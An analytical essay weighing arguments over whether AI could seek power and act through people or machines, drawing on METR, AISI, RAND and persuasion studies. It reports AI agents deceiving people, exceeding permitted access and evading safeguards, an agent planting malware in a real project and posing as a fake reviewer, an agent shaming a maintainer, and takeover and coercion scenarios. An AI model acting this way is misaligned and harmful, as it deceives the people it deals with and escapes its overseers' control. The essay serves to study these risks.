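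The prediction is easier if one of the options is absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about whatever outcome it likes best, so no other option could be better for it. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about others. This makes the theory hard to test, because the agents to which it best applies do not exist yet. He defends only this premise of the case for catastrophe, and is not sure how much weight the whole case deserves, because he thinks it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

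Another criticism concerns one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A rational agent takes the means to the goals it has, and once it gives up a goal, it no longer needs to take the means to it. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist and sells the piano has made no mistake about means. They may have had good reasons to keep the ambition, but those would be reasons for choosing an end, and the theory of instrumental convergence is only about means.

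Defenders of the theory can reply that an agent decides before its goal changes. If engineers propose to rewrite the paperclip maximizer tomorrow, its goal today is still to make paperclips, and refusing seems like an ordinary way to pursue that goal. This reply seems sound when people propose the change, but it is weaker when an agent's goal drifts as it learns, and Southan, Ward and Semler may well be right about that case. In either case, the agent would still have reasons to gather resources.

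### How far an agent would go

Bostrom infers that if something "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad thinks this inference needs a separate argument, even if power would be useful to nearly every agent. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing total power. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity.

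The condition "increase the chances" is also very easy to meet. A lottery ticket increases the chance of becoming rich, but that is not much of a reason to buy one. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it takes to "promote" a goal.

Someone worried about AI could answer that Thorstad has scruples because he is human, while an AI will have them only if training puts them there. Training sometimes goes wrong. In one simulation, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such examples but considers them far too mild, and says that many come from very simple systems. An AI that cared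 slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but to cause a catastrophe it would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that this loss hardly mattered to it.

Thorstad tested the claim on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone on Earth tumours to run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with this aim, and asked whether it would consider doing the same. The answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is a fair reply to stories about machines that take every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent behaves when it is trying to finish a difficult job, since a system can state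 a rule correctly and still break it.

The market may also restrain the more extreme kinds of agent. Grace describes a range of systems that could keep a room at 68 degrees. At one end is an ordinary thermostat, and at the other is a system that buys up research, influences the culture and founds a mining empire to do it. If agents at the extreme end are likely to cause disasters, they should also cause smaller annoyances for their owners, who cannot specify exactly what they want. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Customers therefore have a reason to avoid the most single-minded agents, though it may not be strong enough to protect other people.

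### What real systems have done

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The organisation's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR gathered incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and by what the agent did to avoid detection. Such overreach includes breaking out of a closed test environment, getting around safeguards and using security flaws to reach the internet. METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to complete it.

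METR's finding on power is more reassuring. It is "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios. This does not rule out less egregious actions or unreported incidents. It also excludes cases such as the blackmail by Claude Opus 4, which took place in a scenario that testers had invented. METR gave such demonstrations little weight.

These findings support part of the no-reason objection. The agents METR studied did not appear to want power for its own sake. But they took access that nobody had given them when it helped with the task, and no engineer had to build in a desire for it. The effect on the people whose limits they ignored was much the same whether the agents had worked out that the access would be useful or had picked up a habit that training rewarded. METR also judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability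 and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

The lack of long-term power-seeking is meaningful evidence about these particular models. They relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which people and monitoring programs could read, and a plan lasting months would have been difficult to keep out of that reasoning. The companies' monitors also caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The lack of power-seeking is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. METR found the agents significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating adversaries than at software work that is easy to check. They also had little prospect of gaining great power, and on Tarsney's analysis instrumental convergence predicts least about agents in that position.

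Another possible explanation is that the agents' goals did not extend beyond the task. Grace argues that only long-term goals give an agent a reason to transform the world. In her example, a chess player who mainly wants to win before the clock runs out has no reason to use that time to raise money to play better later.

Longer jobs could help show which explanation is right. If agents' goals end with the task, even much more capable agents should take only what the task requires. If today's agents lack the opportunity to take more, later ones with budgets to manage and months to work should start to acquire money, computing power or access that their jobs do not need, and try to keep them after the work is done.

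## Testing the no-body claim: acting through people

Even if an AI had a reason to act against people, it would still be a program on a server, unable to carry boxes or open doors. Leaving aside robots and attacks on other computers, it would need people to do these things, and they might refuse.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this point in *Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on his website, Idle Words. He asked how Stephen Hawking, the almost completely paralysed physicist, would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could even give up physics to study feline behaviour, but he still couldn't talk an unwilling cat into getting in. Cegłowski argued that a new AI would be in the same position, because it would "have to talk to people to get what it wants". He added that a mind far more intelligent than ours might be no better at thinking like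 a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

Cegłowski is right that understanding someone is different from controlling them. But people, unlike cats, can be hired, and they can be deceived about who is writing to them. Hawking could also have asked somebody else to pick up the cat. Likewise, an AI needs only some people to help it, and they can be the ones who are easiest to persuade. In the same talk, Cegłowski calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and says he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and would arrive half expecting a UFO to abduct him.

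The sceptic can answer that Hawking's helper would have had nothing to lose, whereas an AI trying to take control from humanity would need humans to help it. So it matters whether people would help, and whether they would know what they were helping with.

### Many workers instead of one genius

Holden Karnofsky, who spent much of his career on charity for people in poor countries, thinks the danger does not depend on a single brilliant manipulator. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do, and no more. He assumes that training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The computing used in training would then run one copy for

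10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years,

or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at 5 billion. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists or financial traders and rent more computers, which would run more copies.

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, even though nobody on that planet could touch anything here. He expects the AIs to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers in their own names.

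His argument deliberately leaves out motive. It assumes that the AIs coordinate and that people on Earth would do business with the other planet. People probably would if they did not know who their customers were, or if the planet had been a good employer for years, but far fewer would if they knew its plans.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to their book's chapter *We'd Lose*. They say an AI that can reach users or the internet could get help by "paying, blackmailing, tricking, or even just asking". They point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The crime boss example is less helpful than it seems, because these bosses usually had a reputation and a loyal gang before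 prison, while an AI would have to build both from a distance.

### Paying people

To pay someone, an AI needs money, a way to send it, and an identity that banks and workers will accept. It can fail to get one of these, or the people it hires can do the job badly.

In March 2023, OpenAI described an early example from a test of GPT-4. The model needed a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and sought help from a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Human testers helped with the steps, so the test is better evidence that a model could produce a useful lie than that it could hire someone unaided.

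Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has since gone much further by giving an agent called Luna a shop to run. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had to open the shop and make a profit. Within five minutes it had posted a vacancy online, by the company's account in The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*. It then interviewed applicants by phone and hired two. Some applicants reportedly did not realise that they were talking to an AI.

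Luna is a poor manager. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that it failed to schedule anyone for the opening day and had to call a worker in at the last minute. Four months later the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. One employee said she had to "boss the boss". Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left no staff and forced the shop to close.

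Luna also needed prompting before its first dismissal of a worker. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to look up the policy and assess the worker, then reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

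An earlier Andon Labs project, an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's offices, lost money at first because staff talked the AI into steep discounts.

Later models may stop making mistakes like forgetting a rota. A more important limit is that Andon Labs supplied Luna's legal identity. The company signed the lease, helped with permits and formally employs the staff. So the shop is good evidence that people will work for an AI, but weak evidence that an AI could employ them without a human owner.

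Online marketplaces may make an owner less necessary. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026 where software agents can hire people for physical tasks and hold the payment in escrow. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. Registering is easy, so this figure does not show how many people did any work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that early measurements found both automated hiring and abuse on the site, but that researchers need to repeat them on other platforms before generalising.

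According to the same survey, filters on such sites have to check for combinations of steps that each look harmless. A courier who collects a parcel and a technician who assembles a pump may each have no reason to refuse, even if the finished device is dangerous.

### Persuading them

Persuading people costs less than paying them, but the AI has to reach them, hold their attention, and be trusted enough that they keep reading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, provides the best evidence on how well current systems persuade. It reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

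In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost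 to the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to send 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. On this evidence, current systems persuade by producing more arguments than a person can type, rather than through deep insight into human psychology. This partly answers Cegłowski's worry about minds too strange to understand us, since a system can be persuasive without understanding people especially well.

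In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. An AI that relied on persuasion might therefore have to keep talking to its helpers or get what it needed from them quickly.

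These results are a long way from a takeover. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and giving pennies to a well-known children's charity conflicts with few people's values. Even so, most people who initially opposed a policy did not come to support it. The AI persuaded 48 per cent of them, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders, which included champion debaters.

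### Deceiving them

A deceiver needs a false identity or story and fails if somebody checks, but sometimes nobody does. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, though directing a crowd is much harder than drawing one by mistake.

The most informative case so far is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security challenge given to seven models, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos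 5.

In the worst run, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub that volunteers could help improve. It submitted a change containing hidden malware. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes what happened next. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the program's maintainer. The agent removed the malicious code, claimed to have left it in by accident after private tests, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It also opened a second account and posed as a user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

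Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. The agent had also emailed him and another developer, sometimes with malware attached, but that failed too.

The refusal supports the sceptics. The agent could invent people, but it could not give them a history that others trusted, and anyone with the skill could test its code. But Demir was there partly by chance. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his CV, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries his interview with Reuters. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

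Two facts about the test affect how far its results apply elsewhere. In some runs, the agent was wrongly told in its instructions that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. It was also unclear at first whether the agent knew its targets were real. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) summarises further analyses that AISI and Anthropic published in October. Mythos 5 had continued its attack even after it was told the targets were real. Anthropic called this "a serious failure of alignment" and said its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays.

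### Threats and allies

A threat works only if the AI can do something its target fears and the target believes that giving in will prevent it. Threats also give people a reason to expose whoever makes them.

In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent because the project required a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then published an attack on his character. He told the story publicly in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which calls the attack an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The person who had set the agent running later came forward, but by the maintainer's account the agent wrote the piece autonomously. An agent that knew more about its target might do more harm, particularly if it blackmailed someone with a secret.

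People who already want the same thing are easier to work with. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less, users demanded it back in numbers that surprised some of the company's researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-4o had not been trying to gather supporters, and ask what a smart AI could do if it tried. The episode shows that people can become attached to an AI that isn't trying to win them over. But asking a company to restore a product is legal and takes a few minutes, so it is poor evidence that the same users would hide a server from the police.

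An AI may get more useful help from its owners than from its admirers. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. One of Andon Labs' founders has said the company's vision is "to automate everything, every part of the organization". An AI with owners like these does not have to persuade anyone to give it a budget. If its aims differed from theirs, it would need to stay useful and hide those aims to keep their help.

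### Willing and unwilling helpers

Luna's staff wanted jobs, and the donors were happy to help children. The TaskRabbit worker had a small task to do and believed a lie about who needed it. None of these AIs got people to do something that plainly harmed them. The AISI agent tried to and failed. So current systems can get willing people to do ordinary tasks, but there is much less evidence that they can get people to knowingly act against their own interests.

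This distinction protects people only if they can tell which kind of task they have. Invented numbers show how much that matters. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, and each person independently agrees with probability *a*, reports it with probability *r*, or ignores it. The chance that it gets *n* helpers before anyone reports it is

(*a* / (*a* + *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the AI openly asks people to help overthrow the government, perhaps one in 1,000 agrees and one in 100 reports it. Its chance of finding two helpers before anyone reports it is less than 1 per cent. If it instead offers people fair pay to deliver a parcel, perhaps half agree and one in 1,000 is suspicious enough to report it. Its chance of finding 20 helpers before anyone reports it is then about 96 per cent.

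The formula assumes that one report ends the scheme, which may be too hopeful. Demir reported the malware, but he thought he had caught a human hacker. AISI discovered its agent separately, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

We therefore can't rely on people's refusal as a general defence against an AI without a body. Refusal works well when the request is obviously wrong or when somebody can inspect the work, as the maintainer did. It does little against a harmful project divided into jobs that each look harmless, although an AI would have to manage such a project far better than Luna manages a shop.

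The no-body objection is stronger against an AI taking over through people than against it causing a single disaster that way. A few helpers who did not understand their part might be enough for an attack. Lasting control would need a great many people to keep working for years, long after they could see whom they were working for. Once they knew, the AI would have to offer them something they wanted, frighten them, or find a way to do without them.

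## Testing the no-body claim: machines and the need for human labour

To do without human helpers, an AI would need machines, and software already controls many of them. At a waterworks, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe, a small computer compares the reading with a target, and a motor opens or closes a valve. Anyone who can change the computer's program can move the valve. Engineers call this kind of setup an industrial control system, and power stations, refineries and car factories have them too.

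Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, is the classic case of code damaging physical equipment. At Natanz in Iran, it changed the speed of centrifuges, which spin to enrich uranium, until some of them broke. But its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, knew the plant in detail, and somebody probably had to carry the worm inside because the control network had no connection to the internet. Stuxnet also only broke machines, and keeping centrifuges running takes spare parts and people to fit them.

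### Getting into the machines

An AI would have to break into a plant's network before it could misuse the plant's controls remotely. AISI tests this ability with simulated attacks. One of them has 32 steps on an imitation company network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

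A few weeks later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, so it resembles Stuxnet more closely than the first simulation does.

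Both simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with a foothold inside. AISI says the results do not show how well such a model would do against a defended real-world system. The rate of improvement is probably more informative than any single score. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

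Some evidence also comes from outside simulations. Mythos 5 tried and failed to plant malware in a real program, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither target gave the agents heavy machinery to control, but some power companies may be no better protected than a technology firm.

### Robots and automated laboratories

Robots would give an AI something closer to a body. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) say that millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots. They worry that many of these machines could share a flaw that would let an enemy state or a rogue AI take them all over at once. In one of their scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the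 oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to stop emergency services getting through.

Most of the machines in that count can do only one kind of job. A drone can drop a load on a power station, but it can't replace a worn bearing inside one. Vermeer and colleagues recommend keeping robots specialised, partly for this reason. They worry more about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and a capable onboard AI. In 2025 they considered such robots plausible in the near future but not yet practical.

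Laboratories have gone further because they can be arranged to suit their robots. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 worked out the details of each experiment and the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston carried it out. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the system cut the cost of making a test protein from the previous best of $698 a gram to $422. People chose the problem, set the limits, and improved two of the ingredients just before the biggest jump in performance.

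*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high used a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, writing and running the procedure itself. An AI can therefore do some experiments without a person holding the pipette, at least in a laboratory that people have built and stocked for it.

### Keeping the power on

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue, with good reason, that an AI needs human labour. It runs on chips, which need electricity. People mine the ore, make the chips, run the power stations and drive the lorries in between. If the AI killed those people, it would soon stop working.

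The argument would fail against a *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed this milestone because she thought arguments about whether AI already matches human intelligence were unproductive. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she called it plausible within five to ten years. She later debated this in the magazine Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars.

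In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra asks what would happen if a plague killed everyone. A self-sufficient AI population would keep its power plants running and repair whatever broke. It would also mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch new chips, so that it could grow. She thinks it more likely than not that people will build such a system within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

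#### Hands and touch

Cotra and Lee agree that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year and that these robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that their main problem is the AI controlling them. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more valuable, as better software did for self-driving cars.

Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, though it looks difficult. Picking up an object without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may not even have the sensors to record what a hand feels, which would leave an AI with nothing to learn from. The usual answer is that a robot need not copy us. Self-driving cars have cameras that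 are worse than eyes, but they compensate with radar and lasers, and a robotic hand might similarly combine several crude sensors.

Lee partly accepts this. He says that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs and still get most jobs done. Poor hands may therefore be a smaller obstacle than they seem, although rebuilding the world's machines would take time.

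#### Scale and repair

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. The total made would reach about 10 million by the end of the tenth year, pass 100 million in the fourteenth, and pass a billion in the seventeenth. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. So he and Cotra largely agree about how fast production could grow, but they disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to have begun.

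These totals also assume that the robots last. Lee imagines one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. A factory that makes a million robots a year can sustain a workforce of 10 million if each robot lasts ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasts a week and nobody can repair it. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

Lee's experience with simpler robots supports his caution. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. Whether this applies to Cotra's forecast depends partly on how much AI speeds up engineering, and sidewalk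 robots are weak evidence about that.

#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing, and much of this is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and rarely write down.

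Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these jobs because chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so the AI would already know much of what the workers knew. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest from textbooks and experiments, though it would do each job badly at first. Lee doubts that automating the factories would be so profitable, since he expects that machines already do most of the routine work there and people are mainly needed when something breaks.

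Cotra's first answer is also weaker outside the chip industry. As Collier points out, a chip factory depends on mines, transport and thousands of component makers, many of which have less reason to automate every task. Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. If those robots arrive late, a self-sufficient AI will too, however good the chip factories become.

#### A route without robots

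Machines may be able to replace human labour without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee expects that enough clever AIs would eventually find some way to replace human labour, but thinks it might take decades. The answer depends on how much a superintelligence could discover without long series of experiments, so nobody can settle the question from trends in robotics. Present AI systems also offer little evidence about it.

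### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI might be able to do without skilled workers long before it can do without workers altogether. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI tells them, with the AI supplying the expertise. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

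Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers would be needed. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do what the robots could not. Lee thinks the number would be far larger because the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the other 1 per cent. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

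The idea also assumes that an AI can turn beginners into competent technicians. The best test of this so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

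The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

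This result does not rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers combined all the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (moderate harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit). People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish it.

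The reason for the failures matters more for predicting what later systems could do, since a cleverer AI might not help beginners much if their problem was clumsy hands. Bad advice seems to have contributed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that the advice has since become more accurate, which should remove at least part of the obstacle.

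AI already helps beginners much more at a computer than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Laboratory trials of newer models have been slower to appear. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described the company's own trials as at an early stage.

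The trial probably underestimates how well Cotra's arrangement would work, because its participants decided when to ask for help, and about 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image. An AI watching through a camera could correct mistakes as they happened. But the trial was also too easy in one respect, because the organisers supplied the building, equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues warn that it doesn't show whether beginners could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project by themselves. An AI with only unskilled workers would have to manage both.

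### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and the later one on robots, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate.

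They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Using all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The RAND team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them while the economy collapsed. RAND wrote that by then "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down," in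 a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). RAND could not say whether extinction by this route was likely, but did not rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them would be enough. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, but still an enormous amount to manufacture without anyone noticing. The Sociable also quotes RAND's admission that AI's role was unclear.

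RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The last is very close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to these three methods. This is fair, though an example of a fourth would make it more persuasive. Its better argument is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and that was enough to make the country surrender. An AI that gained control in the same way could then take its time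 over its other goals.

But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy their cities afterwards. An AI without soldiers or robots would find it much harder to make a surrender last. The example is still a good reason not to treat RAND's findings about extinction as findings about takeover, which RAND did not study.

### Whom dependence protects, and for how long

The sceptics are right that an AI has a strong reason not to kill everyone if it needs people to keep it running and wants to keep running. An AI that planned carefully would not cause human extinction before it could do without us, and every forecast in the Asterisk debate puts that independence at least a few years away.

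AI's need for human labour protects only the people it needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but even 80 million would be only about 1% of the world's population. In practice, it would be very hard to kill the rest and keep the power stations staffed, since the engineers have families and buy food from the same shops as everyone else. But that difficulty depends on how interconnected the economy is, which could change as AI takes over more of the work.

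An AI's dependence on human labour does even less to prevent takeover. Rulers have always relied on the labour of the people they ruled, and the slaves or serfs who fed landowners often greatly outnumbered them. Workers can exploit this dependence only if enough of them strike together and can hold out longer than the ruler. If they stopped running the power plants an AI needed, they would also lose their own electricity. If the AI controlled wages or food deliveries, it could punish the strikers and reward everyone who went back to work.

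Coercion would become easier as the number of necessary workers fell. Tens of millions of people in many countries are difficult to watch or threaten. As Cotra says, once only thousands or hundreds are needed, an AI might manage with a small group who were forced to help or had willingly changed sides.

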